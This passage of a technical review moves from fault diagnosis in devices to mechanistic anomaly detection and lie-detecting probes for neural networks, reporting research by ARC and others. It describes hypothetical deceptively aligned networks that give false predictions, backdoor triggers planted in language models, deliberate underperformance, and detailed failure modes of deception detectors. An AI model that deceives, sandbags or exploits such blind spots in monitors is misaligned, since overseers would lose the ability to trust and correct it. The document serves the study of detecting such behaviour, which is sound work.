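In *Process-Based Diagnosis*, Collins (1993) tried to explain unforeseen failures without listing any faults. A broken device still obeys the laws of nature, so his model describes the kinds of physical process that can occur, such as flow and boiling, and the structure of the particular device. The program assumes that the processes it has identified are the only ones acting on the device, but it can withdraw that assumption, just as GDE can withdraw the assumption that a component works.

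Suppose the water level in a container is falling although all the valves are closed. The program first looks for assumptions whose removal would resolve the contradiction. One is that a certain valve is closed, and another is that no unknown process is removing water. It then searches the physics for processes that could remove water, and one of these is a flow out of the container along an unknown path. This is a leak, although nobody has described leaks to the program as a fault.

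A larger example has seven containers connected by pipes and pumps, and the level in one of them rises when it should fall. The program finds that one of two valves may be open, that a pump may be running, or that an unknown process may be adding water. For the unknown process it suggests condensation, an unknown pump or an unknown pipe. Collins admits condensation would be too slow to cause a visible rise, but the program cannot rule it out because its model records only whether a quantity rises or falls, not by how much. The diagnosis took over nine minutes on a workstation of the time, and diagnosing a leak in a grid of 36 containers took 50 minutes.

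Collins invented these test cases, and his theory of fluids covers every fault in them. They show that the method can find an unlisted fault if the physics is complete, but not that anyone can write down all the physics a real device needs. He calls his theories clearly inadequate for many more complicated systems, and says that processes such as corrosion and fracture still need to be added. Still, a list of physical processes is probably easier to complete than a list of faults, since one process, such as flow, covers leaks of every kind.

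Like the axioms of Friedrich and colleagues, which Collins wrongly credits to Struss and Dressler, his theory excludes a lamp that shines without power.

### Learning normal behavior from recordings

A monitor can also learn what is normal without an engineer's model. *Inductive System Health Monitoring with Statistical Metrics* (Iverson, 2005) describes NASA's Inductive Monitoring System (IMS), which learns from recordings of a system working properly. It groups similar sets of readings and stores each group as a box with one dimension per reading, running from that reading's lowest value in the group to its highest. During operation, IMS measures how far the current readings are from the nearest box. A pressure and a valve position that are each common may still be far from every box if they never occurred together in the recordings.

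Iverson tested IMS on data from the last flight of the space shuttle Columbia. Foam struck the left wing about 82 seconds after launch, and the shuttle broke up during re-entry. IMS had learned from ten earlier Columbia flights, using four temperature sensors in each wing. Shortly after the impact, the left wing's deviation from the learned data began to climb, and it reached nearly three times the right wing's. Mission controllers did not notice any sign of damage until re-entry, more than two weeks after launch.

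The telemetry looked normal to mission control despite the damage, but IMS flagged the same data as abnormal. Whether a fault's readings all look normal therefore depends partly on how closely the model describes normal operation.

Iverson ran the test after investigators had established which wing was damaged and when, a great advantage over real monitoring. The test also covers only one accident. False alarms are the main difficulty for a monitor of this kind. Iverson suggests a warning level that about 96% of normal readings stay below. Columbia's sensors supplied four sets of readings a second, so a normal flight would exceed that level about once every six seconds on average. One high reading therefore means little, and operators would have to look for a sustained rise like the one in the left wing. Normal conditions that did not occur in the training flights can also look like a fault.

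IMS needs no list of components or connections, so a bridge, a foreign object or a failing sensor can trigger it if it changes the readings. Without such a list, though, IMS cannot work out which component is faulty. It could point to the left wing only because Iverson had built a separate model for each wing.

### Whether a fault list can be complete

For some models, a complete list of faults exists. An inverter has one input and one output, and each can only be 0 or 1. If the output depends only on the input, the inverter can behave in four ways: it can invert, copy its input, always output 0 or always output 1. Adding "copies its input" to the two stuck-at faults therefore completes the list, and GDE+ can safely clear an inverter that passes both tests. Collins notes that a gate with two inputs can behave in only 16 ways.

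The "if" in that argument excludes the slow inverter, an inverter that fails intermittently and one whose output wire touches another wire. A proof that the list is complete within the model cannot show that the model covers everything that can happen to the device. A bridge between wires, for example, defeats even a list that contains all 16 behaviors of every gate.

Abbott's cases show that such gaps matter outside the laboratory, since experts helped write the rules, which still had no entry for a broken fan. The cases do not show how common the gaps are. Draphys was a prototype with a short list, to which a broken fan could easily have been added. The cases came from accident and incident reports, which leave out the many failures that crews and mechanics handle without trouble. For everyday repairs, a short list may be enough, as it was for THYC's thyristors.

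## The case for finding abnormal mechanisms in neural networks from normal behavior alone

A neural network has no designed components and no specification of what its parts should do, so nobody can write the kind of model that GDE uses. But developers have many examples of a network behaving well. In the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (November 2022), Paul Christiano proposed using such examples to define normal behavior. The Center looks for ways to keep AI systems aligned with what people intend. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a network to report what it has worked out internally.

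The proposal starts from a *trusted set* of inputs on which researchers assume the network behaves normally. They look for an explanation of why it behaves normally on these inputs. If the network later produces an output that the explanation does not account for, they flag it, even if the output looks fine. Christiano calls this *mechanistic anomaly detection*. Like a weak fault model, it needs no description of failure, so nobody has to know in advance what deception or tampering looks like inside a network.

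### A diamond in a vault

In Christiano's example, a diamond lies in a vault under several cameras, and a network predicts what the cameras will show over the next hour. If the owner uses these predictions to choose a plan for protecting the diamond, they could choose one under which a thief takes the diamond and tampers with the cameras, because the predicted pictures look the same as if the diamond were safe. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes the general risk that people will use a powerful predictor to choose actions without being able to tell good results from results that only look good.

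Suppose that the diamond really stayed in place in every trusted case, and that the network makes its predictions by simulating physics. The explanation of the steady picture is then roughly that a diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms, so it reflects light in the same way from one moment to the next, and the cameras pick up that light. This explanation fails for each theft that Christiano considers:

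- If the thief tampers with the cameras, the pictures no longer come from light reflected in the vault.
- If the thief swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the atoms have changed, and the picture is steady only because someone made a good copy.
- Even if the copy matches the diamond atom for atom, the explanation fails. Diamonds normally stay the same because small disturbances do not change them, but here a large disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement.

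To state the idea generally, let f be a number that measures some property of the network's output, such as whether the predicted pictures show the diamond. Let E[f] be its average over the trusted set. For a new input z, Christiano asks how much of the difference

f(z) − E[f]

comes from the reasons that explain the variation of f over the trusted set, and how much comes from new ones. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, while this method looks for unusual processing. A network may process a strange input in its usual way, or an ordinary one in a strange way.

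### Why checking outputs is not enough

Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, gives the example of a network that manages someone's money by trading stocks, moving money between accounts and paying taxes. A scoring program checks that these actions look legal and rewards the network for making a profit. The network can earn a high score by trading well or by laundering money and covering its tracks.

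If developers knew of a sign in the outputs that revealed the laundering, they could make the scoring program check for it, and laundering with that sign would no longer score well. The available checks on outputs therefore miss any deception that still scores well. Neyman argues that developers may have to analyze the network's internal processing to find such deception.

GDE had the same problem when errors in M2 and A2 canceled at G, and it needed other readings to find them. Developers can easily read every internal value of a neural network, but they have no specification of the right values, so they have to use the explanation instead.

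Christiano expects the method to cover failures with quite different causes. One is *deceptive alignment*, in which a network behaves well in training only because this serves some other aim. In his example, a network whose goal is to get more paperclips predicts videos accurately in training to survive. Once in use, it gives false predictions to help a robot rebellion that would lead to more paperclips. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Christiano's collaborator Mark Xu, presents anomaly detection as a possible warning of such a "treacherous turn".

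In another of Christiano's examples, a network predicts honestly but reasons that it may be in a simulation whose makers want to influence it. At key moments it expects them to introduce errors, so it changes its predictions. Few people would put this on a list of known failures. If the method works, it should flag this network and the paperclip network in the same way, because in both cases the processing differs from what produced the good behavior on the trusted set. Developers could then stop the network and retrain it on that input. Christiano notes that this may not be enough if even a short shutdown would be catastrophic, or if nobody can judge what the network should have done.

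### A circuit with two ways to output 1

Neyman shows the idea on a circuit that is small enough to check by hand. It takes three positive integers, a, b and c, and outputs 1 if

max(a, b) = max(b, c)

and 0 otherwise, where max means the larger of two numbers. If b is at least as large as both a and c, both sides equal b and the output is 1. Otherwise b is smaller than a or c. If b is smaller than a, the left side equals a, so the right side can match it only if c equals a. The same argument works if b is smaller than c. So the circuit outputs 1 either because b is at least a and c, or because a equals c.

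Neyman puts the probability of the usual reason at about a third and describes the other as extremely rare. If each integer is a random whole number from 1 to 1,000, the usual reason applies to 33.4% of inputs. The rare reason accounts for another 0.05%, where a equals c and b is smaller than both. About one in 670 outputs of 1 therefore comes from the rare reason.

Now suppose a program has to estimate the circuit's output on particular inputs from a single explanation, called π:

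If b ≥ a and b ≥ c, the circuit outputs 1.

| a, b, c | Two sides | Actual output | Estimate from π | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 8, 5 | 8 and 8 | 1 | 1 | Usual reason |
| 7, 2, 7 | 7 and 7 | 1 | Close to 0 | Flagged |
| 7, 2, 5 | 7 and 5 | 0 | Close to 0 | No output of 1 to explain |

For 3, 8 and 5, the condition in π holds, so the estimate is 1. For 7, 2 and 7, it does not hold, and π does not cover the case where a equals c. Without that fact, a match between the two sides would be an unlikely coincidence, so the estimate is close to 0. The actual output is 1, and this gap triggers the flag. The program needs no description of the rare case. A check on outputs could not separate the first two rows, since both outputs are 1.

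### From the circuit to a network

For a neural network, Neyman replaces π with a set of *features*, which might be simple functions of the network's weights. Developers would learn the features during training by gradient descent, the same method of gradual adjustment that trains the network. Together, the features should explain why the network's average score on the trusted set is high. As with the circuit, the output for a new input is abnormal if the actual score is high but the estimate from the features is low.

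The estimating program in this account is hypothetical. Neyman did construct an efficient one for circuits of logic gates, which meets two requirements:

- The estimate of how often a circuit outputs 1 must equal the average of the two estimates with one input fixed at 0 and at 1.
- The estimates must agree with any proof the program receives about how often circuits output 1.

It can give impossible estimates, such as a probability below 0. Neyman proved that no efficient program can meet both requirements and always keep its estimates between 0 and 1, unless two classes of computing problems, P and PP, are the same. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), a later paper from the Center, gives a semi-formal account of how explanations could make anomaly detection possible.

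Christiano suggests first trying the idea where researchers already know that two mechanisms lead to the same output. For example, a language model may write that one event happened at 12:03 and another at 12:04 either because the events were a minute apart or because the second was due almost exactly 24 hours after the first. Researchers could also train a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a particular trigger, into a network. A detector that had seen only clean inputs would then have to recognize inputs that set off the backdoor. Christiano expects this to be much easier than finding a backdoor without seeing the trigger.

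### How the method compares with GDE

The following comparison is new and does not come from Christiano or Neyman.

| Role | GDE | Mechanistic anomaly detection |
|---|---|---|
| System description | An equation for each component, plus the wiring | An explanation of the network's good behavior on the trusted set |
| Observations | A few readings, such as F=10 | The new input and all the values the network computes from it |
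| Starting assumption | Every component is normal | The output has the usual causes |
| Conflict | A set of components that cannot all be normal | An output that the explanation does not account for |
| Diagnosis | An assignment of normal or abnormal to every component | A judgment that one output is normal or abnormal |

In the a, b, c circuit, π corresponds to the system description, and the observations are the inputs 7, 2 and 7 and the output 1. The gap between the output of 1 and an estimate near 0 corresponds to a conflict.

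The comparison fails in several ways, and the first is the source of the idea of "normal". GDE's equation for an adder comes from a specification and holds for every pair of numbers, including pairs nobody has tried. The explanation of a network covers only the mechanisms at work on the trusted set. If the network has a good way of handling a situation that isn't in that set, the method may treat it as abnormal. NASA's monitoring system IMS is closer to the network method in this respect because it learned normal readings from recordings of earlier flights, but it has no explanation of what produces the readings.

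The word "abnormal" also applies to different things in circuits and neural networks. A faulty multiplier has departed from its design and stays faulty until someone replaces it. A deceptive network may have the same weights when it deceives someone as it had the day before, so the method has to judge each output separately.

A contradiction is also different from a statistical mismatch. If the model is right, a reading that contradicts GDE's prediction proves that at least one component in the conflict is faulty. *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* (2014) points out that methods of this kind rest on logic, where a conclusion either follows or does not, and are hard to extend to probabilistic systems. Sherlock uses probabilities, but it still eliminates any candidate that a reading contradicts. The explanation of a large network, by contrast, might account for 90% of the score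 on one input and 60% on another. Developers would have to decide how large a gap to flag, and a lower threshold would catch more cases but raise more false alarms.

Finally, a flag shows only that the explanation falls short. It may not point to a part of the network or a kind of misbehavior, whereas a conflict in GDE gives a repairer a list of suspect components. A reply in the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post about the Center's plans, gives the example of a network that deliberately plays chess badly. The Center's methods would only give a lower estimate of its chance of winning and would never show that the network was not trying.

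Unlike the proposed detector, GDE never clears a component, even when the component's output is right. The detector screens a network's outputs and has to let most of them through, so it has to accept a good fit with the explanation as sufficient. If the explanation is too loose, the detector will let abnormal outputs through as well.

### Harmless behavior that is new

Christiano raises the problem of false alarms himself. Suppose that nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case. On a new input, the network may predict a steady picture for any of these reasons:

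1. Nobody tries to steal the diamond.
2. Someone tries, but a clever defense stops them.
3. Someone steals it and tampers with the sensors.

The method should flag the tampering, but it may also flag the clever defense, because neither was part of the explanation for the trusted set. The owner would then get the same alarm whether the protection succeeded or failed. Vaniver, a commenter on the 2022 post, objected that in the typical important case, people want a system to do things for unusual reasons.

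One reply is that an AI system restricted to familiar mechanisms could still do better than people at many tasks. Developers worried about deceptive alignment may also be able to accept such flags and examine the new cases more closely. That extra scrutiny is reasonable if new cases are rare, but less so if they come up every day.

Christiano puts more weight on using two sensors to tell the defense from the tampering. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate in front of the camera. In the trusted cases, the camera and the plate agree because both depend on the diamond being there. A clever defense is new, but it keeps the diamond there, so the sensors agree for the usual reason. Tampering changes what each sensor shows without keeping the diamond in place.

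The program would look for a set of mechanisms that explains nearly all the agreement between the sensors on the trusted set, and also explains each sensor's reading on the new input. Among such sets, it would choose the one that explains the least of the agreement on the new input:

- With the clever defense, any such set must include the fact that the defense keeps the diamond there. It must also include the link from the diamond's presence to the agreement between the sensors, because the trusted cases depend on that link. So it explains the agreement on the new input too, and there is no flag.
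- With tampering, the set can include the effect on the camera and the effect on the plate, but leave out the fact that a single plan caused both. The agreement then has no explanation, and the program flags it.

This works only if explanations can be split into separate links in this way and several sensors depend on the fact the owner cares about. In 2022, Christiano had mostly put the idea aside until the Center knew more about what its explanations would look like.

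### A trusted set that is not clean

If the trusted set includes some tampering, a complete explanation of the network's behavior will include it, and later tampering will look normal. Christiano proposes choosing a small number ε that is larger than the share of bad cases in the trusted set. Any set of reasons that explains at least 1 − ε of the behavior counts as "plausibly good". A new output is suspect if even one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

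In the a, b, c circuit, suppose the rare reason is the bad one and the trusted set is a large random sample that includes it. With integers up to 1,000, the rare reason accounts for about 0.15% of the outputs of 1. If ε is 1%, the usual reason is plausibly good by itself because it explains the other 99.85%. It does not explain the output for 7, 2 and 7, so the method flags that output. If ε is 0.1%, the usual reason no longer explains enough by itself. Only the two reasons together are plausibly good, so the method does not flag the output.

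A larger ε also lets the method leave out rare but harmless reasons. In Christiano's example, a steady picture has a billion equally important causes and ε is one in a billion. The program could leave out any one of them, so it might flag a picture that depends on just that one. He thinks a smaller ε, or plans that rely on the usual mix of reasons, would keep such false alarms manageable. But no value of ε works well if the bad mechanism is more common in the trusted set than some good one, because any ε large enough to leave out the bad mechanism would also leave out the good one.

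Deceptive alignment is a harder case, because the bad mechanism may produce every trusted output. The paperclip network predicted videos accurately because this served its aim, and it later makes false predictions for the same reason. The explanation that it chooses whatever output leads to the most paperclips would cover both the accurate and the false predictions.

Christiano hopes to tell the two apart by looking at what makes the outputs vary. During training, the predictions differ from video to video because the network's information about the videos differs, while its decision to be accurate stays fixed. Later, they differ because of its strategy. Whether a detector could use this difference depends on how detailed the explanation is. With a coarse explanation, the detector would miss the betrayal, and with a very detailed one, it would flag many harmless outputs. Christiano does not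 show that some level of detail avoids both problems.

### Whether anyone can find the explanations

All these replies assume that researchers can find explanations of a network's behavior. Christiano wrote in 2022 that this seemed quite difficult and had a good chance of being impossible. David Matolcsi, who worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) from October 2023 to January 2025, gives detailed reasons for doubt in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations*. ARC itself drew attention to his posts.

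Matolcsi worries mainly about facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words usually appear together in its training data. The real explanation is historical, so the researchers have to accept the pattern as given. But then they could also accept as given that "the model behaves nicely when we ask it to", which would leave unexplained exactly the behavior that deception might produce. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which patterns the researchers may accept.

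He also worries that a program searching for good explanations might waste effort on theories the network does not use. A network may use the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without any theory connecting them, but the program might still spend its time working out the theory of gravity. Finding the explanation could then take far more computing than training the network, and the search might never reach the parts that matter for safety.

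Another difficulty is that people often explain events by someone's goals. We expect food in a shop because competent staff have the job of putting it there. We could similarly explain the steady picture by a competent AI system whose goal is to make the cameras show a diamond, but this explanation fits tampering with the cameras as well as it fits protecting the diamond.

In 2026 someone who had returned to the Center wrote in a reply to Matolcsi's post that the Center had given up the idea that some facts about a network's own calculations need no explanation. It now wants to explain all of them and take only facts about the outside data as given, preferably simple ones. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny share of the network's parameters. But the claim that a particular network always behaves nicely is about as complicated as the network itself, so the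 method should not accept it as given.

The reply also answers the worry about wasted effort by proposing an explanation that has about as many parameters as the network and covers the structure the network has learned. An estimating program would work out finer details only when someone needed them. This target is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticized but, according to the reply, it makes the agenda look much more ambitious. The agenda now depends largely on whether anyone can explain all of a network's calculations.

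The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes another obstacle, which comes from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading the code reveals no more than running it. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, studying the finished network would not reveal how it works. The Center therefore plans to watch training and record new structures as they form.

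### The Center's work in 2026

According to the same overview, mechanistic anomaly detection has become an optional part of the Center's plans, and nobody has managed to turn the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Many researchers there remain optimistic, but the work is "mostly on the back burner" while the Center tries to understand why networks perform well.

Most of the effort now goes into estimating a network's behavior from its weights rather than from samples of its outputs. The Alignment Research Center has a program that estimates the average output of a simple type of network on random inputs. On average over different choices of weights, it does this more efficiently than running the network on many samples. The Center has also started a public contest to improve its estimates for networks with random weights. Anomaly detection would need explanations of what training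 has added to a network, and according to the overview, the Center does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example.

Christiano, who returned in 2026 as executive director, gives the Center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC* he calls it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but more likely than not that finding the explanations is much harder than finding the phenomena. He still believes explanations would help developers train networks according to the causes of what they observe, such as a diamond that is really there. He has not spent much time on this recently because he expects finding explanations at all to be the main difficulty. The 10% chance is less discouraging if the alternatives are also doubtful, and according to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he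 thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence.

Other researchers have used features of a network's internal activity to define what is normal, without full explanations. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) reports that detectors built this way work well on some tasks, but that none works across all models and tasks.

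## How detectors of abnormality compare with detectors trained on known deception

Developers can train a detector on examples of the behavior they fear instead of defining normal behavior. They label some of a network's outputs as honest and others as lies, tampering or responses to a planted trigger, then train the detector to distinguish the two groups using the network's internal activity. This is the counterpart of a strong fault model because the detector learns from known failures.

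A detector fitted only to normal behavior may flag anything unfamiliar, such as the clever defense that keeps the diamond in its vault. A lie detector should ignore a new situation unless the network is lying, so supporters of lie detection expect fewer false alarms. They also expect the alarms to be more useful, because a developer who learns that an answer is a lie knows what to check, while one who learns only that the processing was unusual still has to do most of the diagnosis.

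### Probes for lying

Most of these detectors are *linear probes*. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Training sets the weights so that the total is high for lies in the training examples and low for honest answers. Running a probe takes almost no extra computation, since the model calculates the activations anyway.

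Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 2025 recipe for training a deception probe. The researchers give a model the same simple fact, such as one about the blue whale, once after an instruction to pretend to be honest and once after an instruction to pretend to be deceptive, so the probe can learn only the difference that the instruction makes. They leave out the last five tokens (words or parts of words) so that the probe cannot learn whether the sentence turns out to be true.

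Researchers usually score such detectors by *AUROC*, the probability that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest answer. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank honest answers as more suspicious than lies. The blue-whale type of probe scored above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations. Neither behavior has much to do with reciting facts, so one probe seemed able to detect deception in general.

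### Distance from the normal average

A detector of abnormality needs a measure of how unusual an internal state is. The most common one is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which is the distance from the normal average, adjusted for how much normal states usually vary and which of their numbers vary together:

d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here x is the list of numbers for the new input, μ is the average of these lists over the trusted set, and Σ is a table of how much each number varies and how each pair of numbers varies together.

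Suppose an internal state has only two numbers. Over the trusted set, each averages 5 and has a standard deviation of 1, and they usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8. If a and b are the two numbers' differences from their averages, the formula becomes

d² = (a² + b² − 1.6ab) / 0.36

| State | Ordinary distance from (5, 5) | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| (7, 7) | 2.8 | 2.1 |
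| (7, 3) | 2.8 | 6.3 |

In both (7, 7) and (7, 3), each number is two standard deviations from its average, which is not very unusual. But in (7, 3) one number is high while the other is low, which hardly ever happens in the trusted set. If the numbers follow bell curves, about one normal state in nine is at least as unusual as (7, 7), while only about two in a billion are at least as unusual as (7, 3).

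In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this measure. They trained language models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob. In addition problems, for example, the first digit of Bob's answers was one too high, so 12 + 14 was 36. They fitted the average and spread to Alice's easy questions only, then measured how well the distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The detector had seen no examples from Bob, yet its average AUROC over 11 sets of questions was as high as 0.95.

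This result had a weakness because a detector could do well just by reacting to any name other than Alice, which appeared in every trusted prompt. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, David Johnston and colleagues replaced Alice with 16 names and Bob with another 16. They fitted their detectors to prompts with four of the names that replaced Alice and tested them on names the detectors had not seen. Detection became harder on nearly every task, often much harder.

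They tried many detectors on two models of similar size. These are the average AUROCs over all the detectors for four of the tasks:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 |

For Llama at least, the detectors did well on arithmetic but poorly on most other tasks. They failed partly because Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently on some tasks. But it did learn this for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did no better than guessing. The population test was also unfair in one respect, because the right answer was nearly always "yes" for the easy questions and "no" for the hard ones.

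They also compared the Mahalanobis distance with a supervised probe trained to tell common misconceptions from correct statements. On Mistral, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.64 at separating the Bob-like prompts from the Alice-like ones, while the Mahalanobis distance reached 0.82. So a detector fitted only to normal behavior did better than one trained on a related kind of error. But Bob's mistakes come from faulty rules and are not attempts to deceive, and a probe trained on those mistakes would probably have done much better than the Mahalanobis distance.

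### Whether two inputs rely on the same parameters

The Mahalanobis distance measures the network's state but not how that state leads to the output. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, instead measure whether the network's output for a new input depends on the same parameters as its outputs for trusted inputs. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, mostly weights in a neural network. The method adapts *influence functions*, which statisticians developed to estimate how much one data point affects a model's results.

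The procedure has three steps:

1. Change all the parameters slightly and at random, keeping them close to their trained values, and repeat this hundreds of times.
2. After each change, calculate the *loss* for every trusted input and for the new one. The loss is low if the network still gives its original answer with high probability.
3. Calculate how closely the new input's losses follow each trusted input's losses, and average the correlations.

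The score of a new input x is the average of corr(loss(zᵢ), loss(x)) over the trusted inputs zᵢ. A low score means that the trusted inputs do not account for the output.

Imagine an image classifier that someone has tampered with, so that it calls anything with a small checkerboard pattern an airplane. The losses in this table are invented for illustration:

| Input | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with the trusted airplane |
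|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | |
| New airplane | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.99 |
| Cat with a checkerboard | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |

The network gives both airplanes and the cat the same output. It recognizes the airplanes partly by their wings, so a change that weakens its recognition of wings raises both of their losses. The cat's label depends on the checkerboard, and its losses rise and fall for other reasons.

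The method has a geometric justification. Let g(x) be the gradient for input x, a list of how steeply its loss changes with each parameter. For small changes, the covariance of two inputs' losses is approximately

g(z)ᵀ (βH + γI)⁻¹ g(x)

H describes how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, I is the identity matrix, and β and γ control how far the random changes go. If the two inputs depend on different combinations of parameters, the result is close to zero. A planted trigger that leaves normal answers intact has to work mostly through combinations that hardly affect those answers. Keenan and colleagues checked this on an image network with about 12,500 parameters. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the gradient's squared length for clean images and 1,605 for images with the trigger.

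They also trained a small language model, Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, to give a hostile reply under a particular condition. Both methods had access only to clean examples:

| Condition for the hostile reply | Mahalanobis distance | Influence method |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase in the prompt | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| A biography that identifies the user as a software engineer | 0.55 | 0.98 |

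The improvement on the second condition is large, because the network has to work out the user's job from the text and no single phrase reveals it. On Alice and Bob's arithmetic, the influence method separated the two perfectly. However, this test used the original two names and questions no harder than the trusted ones, so it lacked both difficulties that Johnston and colleagues built into theirs.

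The method tolerates some contamination of the trusted set. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger as the test images, the AUROC of the simplest version fell from 0.98 to 0.93. Adding images with a different trigger to the trusted set made almost no difference. But photographs of house numbers, which the image classifier had never handled, also formed a separate group far from the clean images. The method therefore flags harmless images that are merely unfamiliar, as supporters of lie detectors would expect.

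Planted triggers are convenient because researchers know exactly which outputs are abnormal. But they may be unusually easy to detect, because the training that plants them adds a separate mechanism. A network that deceives through its ordinary reasoning might use nearly the same parameters when it lies as when it tells the truth.

### Deception that the training examples did not include

The strong early results for lie probes have not held up on wider tests. When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on part of a test set and scored it on the rest, it reached at least 0.99 on nine of ten sets. When they used the blue-whale recipe instead, the probe averaged 0.69 over the same ten sets and scored 0.37 on one in which a model is pressured to contradict facts it knows.

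They then wrote 57 different pairs of instructions telling the model to be honest or deceptive. Some described a specific kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. The best single probe averaged 0.72. Choosing the best probe for each test set raised the average to 0.80, but they made that choice after seeing the results. Someone choosing in advance would need to know which kind of deception to expect, and a strong fault model requires the same knowledge.

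Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found a larger gap. They trained probes on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. The average AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.48 depending on the probe's design, slightly worse than guessing. A probe trained on half of each test set averaged 0.93 on the other half, so the activations did contain information that distinguishes these lies, but the original probes had learned to detect something else. Training on all three kinds of lie together never gave the best result.

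The worst case was a model that denied having dangerous knowledge that it did have. Most probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19 there, so they ranked an honest answer as more suspicious than a lie more than 80% of the time. The two-number example shows how this can happen. Suppose that normal states center on (5, 5) and the known lies center on (7, 3). A probe trained on these examples will subtract a state's second number from its first, which gives 0 for a typical normal state and 4 for a typical lie. If a new kind of lie produces the state (3, 7), its score is −4, so the probe rates it as less suspicious than a typical honest answer. The Mahalanobis distance flags it, because it is 6.3 from the normal average, as far as the center of the known lies. Neither detector would flag a lie that produced (7, 7).

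Probes can also learn something that merely accompanies lying in the training examples. von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes for this. In one test, the user asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The right answer comes in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. A probe that detects falsehood should flag the wrong answer, but all but one flagged the right answer because they had learned to react to disobeyed instructions. The exception reversed true and false answers on two of the other tests.

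They also asked models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Most probes seemed to work when the true answers came from an ordinary assistant and the false ones from the character, but a probe could do this by detecting the instruction to play a character. When the researchers placed both kinds of answer after the same instruction, one probe's score fell from 0.86 to 0.44 and another's from 0.90 to 0.33.

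This study also provides the best evidence for supervised detectors. Von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on simple facts, adding examples in which the model was told to give the wrong answer. Obeying then required a false answer, so the probe could not confuse obedience with truth. It scored 0.98 on the characters, although its training included no role-play, and 1.00 on all three tests for false cues. Better training examples can therefore help a probe work on kinds of cases it was not trained on. But the researchers had to work out which false cues to remove, and they expect that others remain. On another model, an earlier probe scored almost perfectly on all three tests but only 0.17 on the characters.

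The loss is smaller when the new kind of deception resembles the old one. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, compared lies that a model told on instruction with lies it told because a scenario gave it a reason to. The table shows the AUROC of probes on deception they had trained on and on other kinds:

| Study | Same kind as in training | Other kinds |
|---|---|---|
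| Luikham, spontaneous lies | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Natarajan and colleagues, ten test sets | At least 0.99 on nine | 0.69 on average |
| Moustafa and colleagues, four test sets | 0.93 on average | 0.41 to 0.48 on average |

### Naming the deception and avoiding false alarms

In one experiment on one model, Luikham also tested whether a probe could identify the kind of deception. A probe trained on instructed lies was used to label spontaneous answers as fabrication, omission or honest. It correctly labeled 99.5% of the honest answers, but only 16% of the fabrications and 39% of the omissions. On the same answers, a probe trained on spontaneous lies correctly labeled 93% of the fabrications and 77% of the omissions. So a probe can identify the kind of deception, but when the lies differ from those it was trained on, these labels become unreliable sooner than the simple distinction between honest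 and deceptive.

The expectation of fewer false alarms also has mixed support. Natarajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which lie probes often flagged fiction and role-play. They count these flags as errors because a developer doesn't want alerts about a model that is just writing a story. Von Klinski and colleagues, however, think a probe should flag a false statement that a model makes while playing a flat-earther, because the user reads the same falsehood whether or not the model is playing a role. A developer who trains a lie detector has to decide whether such statements count as lies when labeling the examples.

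The labels can also be wrong. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) discusses the concern that models trained to lie for such experiments may not hold the beliefs they supposedly lie about. If a model has come to believe a false statement, it is mistaken rather than lying, and a probe is right not to flag it. A trusted set avoids this problem, but someone still has to be sure that each trusted output and the processing behind it were normal.

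### Ten anomalies in a million outputs

Suppose a network produces a million outputs, 10 of which are anomalous. A detector that catches 90% of the anomalies and wrongly flags 1% of the normal outputs would flag 9 anomalies and about 10,000 normal outputs, so fewer than one in 1,000 of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 111,000.

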